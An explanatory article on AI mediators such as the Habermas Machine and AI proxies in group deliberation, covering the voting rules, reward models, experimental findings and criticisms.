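# AI mediators and AI proxies in group deliberation

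## What AI mediators and AI proxies do

AI mediators and AI proxies are software systems that take part in group decisions. An AI mediator takes in the views of several people and drafts text intended to be acceptable to all of them. An AI proxy speaks, ranks or votes on behalf of one person, who is usually absent. Both run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known mediator dates from 2024, and by 2026 members of the public could set up their own proxies on a website.

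### Five residents and a question

Suppose a council asks five residents whether to lower the voting age to 16. The residents are invented, but *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) lists this question among those prepared for real groups, usually of five.

Each resident writes a short paragraph in private. Ruth, a teacher, is in favour because her pupils follow politics more closely than their parents do. Dev is also in favour, because he thinks anyone who pays tax on a wage should have a say in how the government spends it. Callum would let 16-year-olds vote, but only in council elections at first, to see how it goes. Joan is against because she thinks most 16-year-olds would copy their parents. Marek is against while schools teach so little about how government works.

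A show of hands would give three to two in favour and throw the reasons away. A mediator works from the paragraphs. It drafts several candidates for a *group statement*, a text that the group could adopt as its shared position. Say there are three:

- A: lower the voting age to 16 in all elections.
- B: lower it to 16 in council elections, teach civics in every school, and review the change later.
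- C: keep the voting age at 18 and teach civics in every school.

Ruth and Dev rank these A, B, C. Callum ranks them B, A, C. Joan and Marek rank them C, B, A. If the council counts only first choices, A and C tie with two each and B comes last. If it compares the drafts two at a time, B beats A by three to two (Callum, Joan and Marek prefer it) and beats C by three to two (Ruth, Dev and Callum prefer it), so B wins, although nobody has changed their ranking. Each method of counting is a *social choice rule*, a procedure that turns individual rankings or votes into one collective result.

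The five then write criticisms of B. Joan complains that "later" could mean never. The mediator produces a new draft that includes a date, and the residents rank again.

Now suppose Callum is working that night and a proxy takes his place. The proxy interviewed him a month ago and stored a note that he supports votes at 16. From that note it writes a paragraph much like Dev's, and it ranks the drafts A, B, C. Draft A now beats both B and C by three to two. The group has adopted a statement that Callum would have voted down, because his proxy swapped two drafts in its ranking. An error of the same size can also be harmless. For example, if Marek were absent instead and his proxy ranked the drafts B, C, A, then B would still win.

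A better interview would have revealed Callum's preference for starting with council elections, but no record of him from last month could include an opinion he would have formed only by taking part. Had he come, he would have read a draft that included Marek's worry about schools, and he might have changed his mind. The central difficulty with proxies is whether they can still represent someone in that case. Mediators mostly avoid this difficulty because the people are there to answer for themselves.

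### Names for the parts

In *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), Fishkin defines *deliberation* as weighing reasons about what should be done, in shared discussion and under good conditions, meaning decent information and a balanced exchange among people who take part conscientiously. The five residents meet this definition only in part, because they never see one another's paragraphs and share discussion only through the mediator's drafts. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes this a central criticism of the Habermas Machine, the mediator that Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. It argues that the design confines people to an individual, private space and values agreement too highly. The first criticism describes the design accurately. Tessler and colleagues modelled the system on a caucus mediator, who sees each party alone before proposing terms, and they concede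 that people who never meet lose the chance to build relationships.

Proxies go by several names. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, call them "digital representatives" and describe representation as making an absent individual's preferences present in the process. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, use the term "pluralistic agents". A *standing proxy* keeps a memory of its person and joins discussions while that person is away.

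A *digital twin* is a language model that has data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. It becomes a proxy when its answers count on that person's behalf in a decision. A market researcher, by contrast, might test a slogan on a thousand twins without telling the people they represent.

Some mediators briefly act much like proxies when they predict how each participant would rank their drafts, and use those predictions to choose a draft before anyone sees them. A wrong prediction does less harm here than it would from a proxy, because the participants then read the chosen draft and can object.

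### The technical ideas

A *language model* is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. It continues five paragraphs and an instruction to find common ground with a plausible group statement. It can also write a plausible paragraph in Callum's name after reading one line about him, using patterns from its training text to fill in whatever the line leaves out.

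*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its output becomes more like them. A mediator might be fine-tuned on group statements that earlier participants rated highly, and a proxy might be fine-tuned on opinions and criticisms that people wrote in past discussions.

Unlike an ordinary language model, a *reward model* produces a score instead of text. A *personalised reward model* uses one person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with a given draft. Running it on every resident's paragraph with every draft gives a predicted ranking of the drafts for each resident.

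A *text embedding* turns a passage into a long list of numbers (768 of them in Tessler and colleagues' study) so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can then calculate whether a group statement is closer to Ruth's paragraph or Joan's, or whether fifty proxies have all written nearly the same thing.

Social choice rules have a formal counterpart that makes the place of the proxy clearer. Jarrett and colleagues write $\theta_i$ for the preferences of participant $i$, $\Theta$ for the set of all possible combinations of preferences, and $\Omega$ for the set of possible outcomes. A social choice function is then a mapping

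$$h: \Theta \to \Omega$$

which assigns one outcome to every combination of preferences. No real procedure has access to $\theta_i$, though. It has only what participants write and how they rank, and when Callum is absent it has only what his proxy writes and how his proxy ranks. A fair rule can therefore return the wrong outcome because the proxy fed it the wrong ranking, as happened above.

### Three design questions

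*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) sorts the choices behind any deliberative system into representation (how a person's view enters the system), aggregation (how the system combines the views) and revision (how the collective result changes when people's views change). These categories also apply to systems without AI, such as a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public meet to discuss an issue and make recommendations. The table compares an assembly with the Habermas Machine, Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's short statements, and Habermolt, Low and colleagues' public site for standing proxies.

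| | How a view gets in | How views combine | How the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Members speak and make written submissions | Members work toward a report with a facilitator | Members persuade one another in the room |
| Polis | Participants vote on short statements | Software groups people who vote alike | New votes and statements keep arriving |
| Habermas Machine | Participants write their opinions | A language model drafts a statement for the group | Participants criticise the draft and the model revises it |
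| Habermolt | A proxy interviews its user, then writes an opinion from memory | Proxies write candidate statements and rank them | Users edit what their proxy wrote or remembers, and the site recounts |

The proxy system differs most from the others in the last column. In an assembly, people can change their minds during the deliberation, and the change shows in what they say next. On Habermolt, any change of mind happens outside the deliberation, and the person then has to tell the proxy about it.

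### Why anyone wants them

The usual argument starts from Fishkin's "trilemma of democratic reform". He claims that institutions that secure any two of political equality, participation and deliberation tend to lose the third. Political equality means that a decision process gives everyone's views equal weight. Participation means that ordinary citizens act to influence policy, ideally in large numbers. Deliberation is the weighing of reasons defined above.

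A national election gives millions of people an equal vote, but each vote counts for so little that voters have little reason to study the issues. An open public meeting or online forum can attract many people and produce real argument, yet the people who turn up are a self-selected and often organised minority. A citizens' assembly gives everyone an equal chance of selection and gives its members time to think, but leaves out nearly everybody. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (2026) describes a trial in the London borough of Camden in which more than 1,200 residents answered a single question about adult social care, but only 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, went on to deliberate over three online sessions.

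Deliberation is the goal most often given up in large-scale politics, and the loss matters because people who deliberate change their minds. In Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend in moderated discussion with briefing papers and experts, and then answers the same questionnaire again. Fishkin found that more than two-thirds of the opinion items across these polls had shifted significantly by the end.

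Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that a mediator could ease the trilemma because software can take in far more opinions than a human facilitator and give each one equal weight by an explicit rule. But the participants' time and effort are still the limit. In the 2024 experiments, each question took a group about 15 minutes, and every participant had to read, write and rank throughout. Low and colleagues argue for proxies on the grounds that a mediator speeds up the mediation without reducing the work each participant has to do.

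In *Augmented Democracy*, a 2019 Q&A that followed his 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo had already identified limited human attention as the central problem. His evidence came from online direct democracy. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million in one public investment round, and only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a site that had invited citizens to vote on Senate bills for over a decade drew a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concluded that better communication technology would not help, because people already had the means to vote but lacked the time to think about hundreds of decisions.

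His remedy was to give each citizen a digital twin that would predict how its owner would vote on every bill before the legislature. The twin would learn from data the owner chose to share, both information supplied for the purpose (questionnaires, corrections when the twin got a vote wrong) and records of daily life (reading habits, purchases, social media). Owners would keep their data in a personal store, pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and switch whenever they liked.

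Hidalgo described the design as a dial. If every twin copied the vote of the local member of congress, the result would be the present system. Citizens could turn the dial from there by handing over anything from one decision in a million to most of them. He wanted the first versions to be unofficial and non-binding, and hoped the verdicts of a "congress of avatars" would start debates among humans. He thought the technology of the time could not yet produce competent twins.

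Language models have since removed much of that last obstacle, and the debate is now about whether anyone should build proxies at all. Anthis and colleagues suggest that, besides saving time, a proxy could contribute on technical subjects its person has no training in, or on policy choices that depend on information a company or government cannot easily share. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express their own views and understand other people's, but should not speak on their behalf, partly because a community needs to be able to verify that a message really represents its members.

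### From Polis to the proxies of 2026

Software proxies are older as an idea than as a working technology. Anthis and colleagues trace proposals for them to 2005 and 2007, under the labels "e-democracy" and "deliberationware". The main steps since then are these:

- 2010s: Polis begins to collect votes on short statements and map where participants agree; Small and colleagues publish an account of it in 2021.
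- 2019: Hidalgo sets out augmented democracy, with a digital twin for each citizen.
- 2022: Bakker and colleagues build a predecessor of the Habermas Machine and try out several ways of weighing participants' preferences against one another.
- October 2024: Tessler and colleagues publish the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science*.
- December 2024: Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, test Hidalgo's idea on policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election.
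- February 2025: Jarrett and colleagues give a formal definition of a good digital representative and fine-tune language models to write opinions and criticisms in place of individual participants.
- May 2026: Low and colleagues report on Habermolt, where standing proxies join discussions while their users are away.
- Later in 2026: Anthis and colleagues report an experiment in which 746 people try being represented by a proxy, speaking for themselves, and giving their views to a single AI system that writes the policy alone.

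## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine uses one language model to draft statements, a second to predict how each participant would rank the drafts, and a vote-counting rule to choose a winner from the predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

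### From private opinions to a final choice

Before deliberating, participants rate how much they agree with a one-line position, for example that the voting age should be lowered to 16. They then have five minutes to privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. These opinions averaged 65 words and usually included both a position and a reason for it.

The drafting model, or generator, receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements. The personalised reward model receives the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score for how much that person is likely to agree. For five people and 16 candidates, it produces 80 scores. Sorting each person's scores gives a predicted ranking, and the Schulze method, explained below, picks a winner from the five predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election, and it takes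 place before any participant has seen a draft.

The system normally holds four of these elections, each on a fresh set of candidates, so participants see four drafts out of 64. They rate each draft for agreement and quality, then rank all four. The system applies the Schulze method again, this time to the participants' actual rankings. Everyone then criticizes the winning draft in writing, again in private. Joan's complaint that "later" could mean never came at this stage.

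In the second round, the generator also receives the winning statement and the criticisms, and the reward model uses each person's criticism as well as their opinion. Participants rank the revised drafts, then each chooses between the first-round and second-round winners, which shows whether the revision was an improvement.

| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The question and all opinions; in round two, also the first winner and the criticisms | 16 candidate statements |
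| Personalised reward model | The question, one person's opinion (later also their criticism) and one candidate | A score for that person and that candidate |
| Schulze method, simulated election | Everyone's predicted ranking of 16 candidates | One draft to show the group |
| Schulze method, real election | Participants' own rankings of four drafts | The group statement for that round |

The generator can add new proposals as well as summarise. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials, describes a session about compulsory voting. The winning draft in the first round was mainly against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. By the end, four of the five opposed fining non-voters, and one still disagreed.

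### Training the two models

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. The generator has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the reward model has 1.4 billion. For training, Tessler and colleagues wrote 175 questions, had Chinchilla produce 10,000 more like them, and kept about 5,500 after review. The generator's training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions and judged the drafts.

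The team trained the generator on drafts that participants had rated highly for quality (an average above 5 out of 7, according to the explainer), paired with the opinions and criticisms behind them. They did this in three rounds of roughly 5,000 examples each, recruiting new participants each time to judge the latest version's drafts.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which describes the machine's predecessor, gives the reason for training the generator on drafts selected for quality rather than agreement. The researchers wanted the generator to keep producing drafts that took different stances, so that a later step could pick the one that suited a particular group. A generator trained only on widely accepted drafts might have lost that variety.

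The reward model learned from rankings. If Ruth ranks four drafts, her ranking contains six pairs, and in each pair the researchers know which draft she preferred. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(a \succ_i b) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{e^{r_i(a)} + e^{r_i(b)}}$$

Here $r_i(a)$ is the score of draft $a$ for a person with opinion $i$, and $a \succ_i b$ means this person prefers $a$ to $b$. If draft $a$ scores one point more than draft $b$, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers $a$. Training adjusts the model until the drafts that people preferred tend to get the higher scores. A smaller part of the training also teaches the model to distinguish high-quality drafts from low-quality ones.

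This small model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that was given instructions but not trained on the task. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues attribute the advantage to fine-tuning on human preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro is from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well current models would do.

### Counting with the Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed his voting method in 1997, and Debian, a free software project, adopted it in 2003. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines it formally, and in an October 2026 update Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use it.

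The Schulze method starts by comparing candidates two at a time. Among the five residents, draft B had the fewest first places but beat both A and C by three to two. It would still do so if Callum ranked the drafts B, C, A instead of B, A, C. A candidate that beats every other candidate in these pairwise comparisons is a *Condorcet winner*, and the method always elects it if there is one.

Sometimes there is none. Suppose seven people rank the drafts as follows:

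- Three people: A, B, C
- Two people: B, C, A
- Two people: C, A, B

Now A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The majorities form a cycle, so every draft loses to some other draft.

Schulze's solution is to count indirect victories too. A *path* from one draft to another is a chain of pairwise comparisons, and it is only as strong as its weakest link. If $N(u,v)$ is the number of people who prefer $u$ to $v$, the strength of the best path from $x$ to $y$ is

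$$P(x,y) = \max_{\text{paths from } x \text{ to } y} \; \min_{\text{links } u \to v} N(u,v)$$

Draft $x$ finishes ahead of draft $y$ if $P(x,y)$ is larger than $P(y,x)$. For the seven people the strongest paths are these:

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, strength 5 | B→C→A, strength 4 | A |
| A and C | A→B→C, strength 5 | C→A, strength 4 | A |
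| B and C | B→C, strength 5 | C→A→B, strength 4 | B |

C beats A directly by a single vote, a win of strength 4. But A beats B and B beats C by wider margins, which gives A a path to C of strength 5. The path outweighs the direct win, so A is elected and the narrowest majority in the cycle is in effect overruled.

### When many drafts are nearly the same

A model that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions will repeat itself, and many voting rules handle repetition badly. Suppose Ruth, Dev and Callum want to lower the voting age, and the other two people want to keep it at 18. The model writes draft A, which supports lowering it, in three slightly different wordings, and draft C, which supports keeping it. If Ruth, Dev and Callum each prefer a different wording of A, a count of first choices gives C two votes and each version of A one. C wins, although a majority prefers every version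 of A to C. The pairwise comparisons avoid this because each version of A beats C by three to two.

Drafts are *clones* if every voter ranks them next to one another. A voting rule has *independence of clones* if removing one of a set of clones never changes the result, except that another clone may replace a removed winner. The Schulze method has this property, which Tessler and colleagues give as their reason for choosing a rule of this kind.

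The property helps more in practice the more often real drafts are clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) analysed 2,581 elections from Tessler and colleagues' data, each with five people ranking four statements. Of these, 36.5% contained at least one pair of perfect clones, about twice the 17.3% that random rankings would produce.

Many more pairs come close, with four people ranking two statements side by side and the fifth putting something between them. Delemazure proved that, with four or more candidates, none of the well-known clone-independent rules in the study keeps its guarantee once even a small share of voters separates a pair. For pairs that one person in five had separated, removing a statement left the outcome intact 83% of the time under Ranked Pairs, a close relative of the Schulze method, and 73% of the time under a count of first choices. Delemazure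 did not test the Schulze method but expects it to behave like Ranked Pairs. These figures come from people's rankings of four statements, while the simulated elections have 16 candidates, which gives near-copies more chances to change the outcome.

Ignoring repetition also has a drawback. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, independence of clones means that all 99 count as one. A slim majority that likes the insult can then make it the group's statement.

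Chooi and colleagues would give minorities a veto in proportion to their size, using the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the 1980s. A coalition with a share $t$ of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a share $1 - t$ of the alternatives to it. With five people and 16 drafts, one person can block the three drafts they like least, because they prefer at least 13 of the 16 (more than 80%) to each of those three. Two people together can block any draft if there are ten others that they both prefer. At least one draft always remains. Even if each of the five people blocks three different drafts, one is left. In the example of the insult, any group larger than 1% of the voters could block it.

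The criticism of the rule is fair, because the Schulze method lets three people out of five completely overrule the other two. The rest of the procedure softens this, since the generator is meant to produce compromises from the start and a losing minority can object in writing before the second round. But neither is a guarantee, and Chooi and colleagues want one that holds for every group, not only on average. They also ask whether 16 candidates, or four finalists, are enough to represent everything the generator might have written.

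### Why rankings and not scores

The reward model produces scores, so the machine could simply add them up. Its predecessor did something close to that. Bakker and colleagues also had a generator write 16 candidates and a reward model score them for each person, but they chose the winner with a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's scores into one number for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

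Here $u_i$ is how much person $i$ is likely to agree, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ it gives the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters. That extreme is called Rawlsian, after John Rawls, the philosopher who judged arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. At exactly $\alpha = 1$, the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores) must replace the formula.

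Say draft X pleases four people greatly and annoys the fifth, while everyone finds draft Y acceptable:

| Draft | Agreement out of 7 | α = 0 (average) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = ∞ (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

X wins at low values of $\alpha$, and Y wins once $\alpha$ passes a threshold between 1 and 2. The designer can therefore use $\alpha$ to set how much protection a dissenter gets. The Schulze method does not offer this choice because it uses only rankings, and X beats Y four to one however strongly the fifth person dislikes X.

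The objection to the formula is that it treats a 7 from Ruth and a 7 from Marek as the same amount of agreement. Bakker and colleagues state this assumption and make it for simplicity, but nothing in the training data supports it. The reward model is trained only on which of two drafts the same person preferred. Adding three points to all of Joan's scores would therefore not change any prediction about which draft she prefers, but it could change who counts as the worst-off member of the group.

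Using scores also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the fifth person would honestly give X a 4. At $\alpha = 2$, X would then win by 6.1 to 5. That person can make Y win by writing an opinion so hostile that the model predicts a 2 for X. A ranking records only that they prefer Y to X, so exaggerating adds nothing. Rankings don't fully prevent manipulation, because a misleading opinion can still influence what the generator writes and how the reward model orders the drafts. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues note that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that repeated use might teach some of them how to manipulate it.

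Bakker and colleagues tested different welfare functions on real groups and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the strongest dissenter's agreement. One likely reason is that the drafts with the highest average agreement already scored well with dissenters. The choice of welfare function may matter more in larger or more hostile groups than in theirs, which had four or five members recruited online.

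Their 2022 study also tested whether a draft depends on the opinions that go into it. In some rounds the researchers silently left out one or two people's opinions. Those people agreed with the resulting drafts less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated the drafts' quality about the same. The gap in agreement shows that the drafts reflected the opinions supplied and were not just pleasant, widely acceptable prose.

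### Where unfairness can enter

Every vote in the procedure is a choice among drafts the generator wrote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up that the system has no mechanism for ensuring variety among these drafts except preventing duplicates. If all 16 candidates recommend lowering the voting age and differ only in the safeguards, Joan and Marek can influence which safeguards win, but draft C can't win under any counting method because it isn't among the candidates.

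They argue that the set of candidate drafts should ideally reflect the balance of opinion in the group, with individual drafts leaning in different directions. Text embeddings could show whether it does by measuring how close each draft is to each side. The measure's designers concede that it has a weakness, because good compromises often contain ideas that no participant wrote, like the turnout proposal in the session on compulsory voting, and it is hard to say whose opinion those ideas represent.

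Errors in the reward model are harder to notice because they happen before anyone sees a draft. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They base this warning on research into other language models and call for tests on specific groups of users. Their training sample came from a crowdsourcing site and had too few people over 65.

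Suppose Marek writes in a dialect the model handles so badly that its predictions for him are little better than chance. The simulated election still gives him an equal vote, one in five, but that vote has little to do with what he thinks. He can rank the four finalists himself and criticise the winner, but the draft he would have liked best may be among the 60 that nobody saw.

The designers propose several remedies. They suggest training the reward model on a wider range of people and writing styles, and showing participants their predicted rankings during the session so they can correct mistakes. The system could also ask someone a clarifying question when its prediction of their preference is uncertain. Changing the count could help too. It could use a range of possible rankings for each person instead of a single best guess, or a rule that a few bad inputs cannot easily sway. These changes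 help against scattered errors but, as Tessler and colleagues accept, do much less if the model mispredicts the preferences of everyone who writes in a certain way.

Showing people their predicted rankings is the most promising of these ideas, because Marek is the person best placed to spot a mistake in his own. But checking them takes a lot of reading. The machine's statements averaged about 126 words in one experiment, so a single set of 16 would run to some 2,000 words, and predicting rankings is meant to spare people that work. A practical version would probably show each person only a few drafts, perhaps those the model placed at the top and bottom of their list.

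### From five people to a thousand

Bakker and colleagues kept their groups small partly because their model could take in only a handful of opinions at once. That limit has largely gone, since by 2024 Gemini 1.5 had room for about a thousand. The harder problem is that no one can readily tell whether a statement based on 1,000 paragraphs has ignored some of them or includes views that nobody expressed. In a group of five, people can check the statement against all five paragraphs themselves. Tessler and colleagues also expect that a statement written to please so many people could be short and bland.

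Their proposed solution is *hierarchical aggregation*, which splits the job into pieces small enough for people to check. For 1,000 residents it would work like this:

1. The residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine helps each table agree on a statement.
2. The tables form ten clusters of ten, and the machine looks for agreement among the ten table statements in each cluster.
3. The machine looks for agreement among the ten cluster statements.

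That makes 111 group statements in all, each built from only ten inputs. Any resident could trace their table's statement up through the levels and see what happened to it at each one. In a similar earlier experiment, researchers had a language model summarise whole books piece by piece, because the model could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

Nobody has tested the plan for deliberation. Even the first level would use tables twice as large as the groups in the 2024 experiments. At the higher levels, the inputs are group statements, but the reward model was trained to predict individuals' rankings from their own opinions. The outline also doesn't specify who would rank the drafts and write the criticisms after the tables finish. If all 1,000 residents do, each of them has more work with every added level. If each table sends a delegate, the delegates have to judge what their tables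 would accept.

Repeated majorities can also distort the result. If each level followed its majority, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. Assigning people to tables at random makes that extremely unlikely, but it creates a different risk for small minorities. A view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table. If every table's statement understates that view a little, it could be gone by the third level, although 100 people hold it. The written record would at least let them see where it disappeared.

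## What the Habermas Machine experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants somewhat preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after a discussion than before. Results were similar in a smaller sample chosen to reflect the UK population. Most critics accept these results but doubt that approval and agreement are the right things to measure.

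### The comparison with human mediators

In this test, human mediators, like the machine, wrote statements based on the private opinions of a small group. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

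A margin of 56 to 44 is modest. If people in groups of five each chose independently at those odds, a majority would favour the machine's statement over the human's in about 61% of groups.

The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they had no critique round. A professional would normally take a draft back to the parties, hear what they disliked and revise it. The result therefore shows that the machine can compete with a trained amateur at writing a first statement, but not how it would compare with an experienced mediator who could revise. Tessler and colleagues care less about beating human mediators than about making deliberation quick, fair and possible for large groups.

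Two checks make it less likely that the preference is superficial. Language models tend to write at length, and readers may mistake a longer statement for a more thorough one, but the preference held when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters also favoured the machine's statements. Participants might like a statement because it repeats their own phrases, but the outside raters had contributed none. However, outside raters can judge only whether a statement is clear and balanced, not whether a participant would endorse it.

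The researchers also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high approval. Choosing a draft that suits the group therefore seems to matter more than how well the drafting model writes.

Approval rose again after the critique round. To test whether this was only because people felt more attached to the new version after spending several minutes criticising the old one, Tessler and colleagues left the critiques out of some revisions. People approved more of the revisions that used the critiques, so that attachment does not explain the whole improvement.

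### How far people moved

After each discussion, participants rated the one-line position again. On the researchers' measure, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. In one cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A proxy working from an earlier interview would miss changes like these.

Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. They said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1% of rounds and reported no such movement in the rest, so the typical participant finished a round with much the same view as before.

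When participants only read one another's opinions, with no mediation, agreement did not rise. Learning what others thought therefore does not alone explain why people moved closer together with mediation. The difference must come from the statement or from what people did with it, which included ranking drafts and writing criticisms. This comparison cannot separate the two.

Tessler and colleagues found a similar effect on people's views when the group's preferred statement came from a human mediator. If that holds up, a well-liked statement can bring people closer together whoever wrote it. The finding is exploratory, because the researchers did not design the experiment to test it. It also covers only the human statements that won, and the groups that preferred them may have been easier to reconcile in the first place.

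The second rating came within about 15 minutes of the first, so the figures don't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later. The size of the change also depends on the question. At a talk described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a political scientist asked about deeply polarised topics such as Brexit. Tessler replied that shifts were small but statistically significant overall, and that views on the most entrenched issues had hardly moved.

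### How much weight the minority got

A group can become more united because the majority gets its way. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to compare each group statement with the opinions of the majority and the minority in that group. In simplified form, the aim is to find the mixture of the two sides that comes closest to the statement:

$$s \approx w\,\bar{m} + (1-w)\,\bar{M}$$

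Here $s$ is the embedding of the group statement, $\bar{m}$ is the average embedding of the minority's opinions, $\bar{M}$ is the average for the majority's opinions, and $w$ is the minority's weight. If $w$ is 0, the statement resembles only what the majority wrote. If Joan and Marek are a minority of two in a group of five, a weight of 0.40 would match their share of the group.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first drafts, almost exactly in proportion, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques, about a quarter more than their share of the group. This is probably because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it than people who are happy with it, and the revision takes in everything they write.

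That is decent evidence against the fear that the machine simply writes up the majority's view. But similarity of meaning is not the same as influence over the decision. Consider two sentences:

- "Some of us worry that schools teach too little about government, but we support votes at 16."
- "Because schools teach too little about government, we support votes at 16 only once every school teaches civics."

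Both contain Marek's worry, and an embedding could place them about equally close to what he wrote, even though only the second concedes anything to him. Embeddings can also place opposite recommendations close together when they share a topic and most of their words.

The average could also hide large differences between minorities. A mean of 0.29 could result from every minority getting its fair share, or from some getting far more and others almost nothing. How strongly minority members agreed with the finished statement is more direct evidence of whether it represented them.

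### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing site, where people sign up to do short paid tasks, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that promotes choosing decision-makers by lot, helped recruit them.

Groups again converged, and on some topics, including prisons and asylum, separate groups shifted in the same direction. This is a stronger result than convergence within groups. If each group had only moved toward its own majority, some would have become more favourable to a proposal and others less, cancelling out much of the movement across the assembly. The shared direction suggests that something in the discussions influenced people in similar ways.

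Good arguments could explain why the groups moved in the same direction, but so could the machine, because one system wrote the statements for every group. If its statements slightly favored one side on asylum, they could have pushed every group that way. Tessler and colleagues looked for a relationship between bias in the machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs, and report finding none. This makes the machine a less likely explanation, although an embedding may not detect a slight bias.

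The virtual assembly was more limited than an ordinary citizens' assembly, whose members hear experts and talk to one another over days or weeks, and may be advising a government that has promised to respond. In the virtual version, people wrote, ranked and criticised statements, and no decision depended on the result. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if real political stakes were involved, but their experiments can't answer that.

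### Replications and newer models

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the full experiment, in the UK or elsewhere. The questions and data are public, and Delemazure used them to study near-identical drafts, but reanalysing old rankings does not show whether a new group would behave the same way.

The nearest newer experiments test AI mediators on other tasks. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) recruited 164 people in the United States to play a seller in a dispute with a buyer, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The 50 human mediators signed up through a crowdsourcing site and, like the British mediators, were not professionals. The condition with no mediator is useful, but settling a dispute between two parties is a different task from drafting a position on asylum for five strangers.

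*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 38 students prepared for a simulated conflict between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a human. The researchers asked the students how confident and well prepared they felt. The experiment concerns coaching before a negotiation and involves no group statement.

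*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. They had not seen any of the AI's work, whereas the British participants had, and generally liked it. Both results would make sense if many people dislike the idea of AI mediation more than the experience of it, but people who stay away never find that out. A process that puts off people who distrust AI would also start with a biased sample.

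The machine's language models are old, and a current model would almost certainly write better drafts. Predicting how a particular person will rank those drafts is a separate skill, and no published test seems to have compared the small reward model with a model from 2025 or 2026. Tessler and colleagues note that the whole system could be built from prompted chatbots. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people and AI would compare today. A current model might well beat it, and so might a professional mediator with a critique round.

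### Whether approval rewards bland text

Selecting drafts by predicted agreement gives some advantage to sentences like "We all want young people to take an interest in politics," which would offend none of the five residents but wouldn't settle anything.

In small groups, the evidence is mostly against the worry that the machine succeeds by writing vague statements everyone can accept. Participants found its statements more informative than the human ones. In the simulated election, matching a draft to a particular group helped, which it would have done very little if vague drafts were doing well. The test in which Bakker and colleagues left out some people's opinions is also evidence against this worry.

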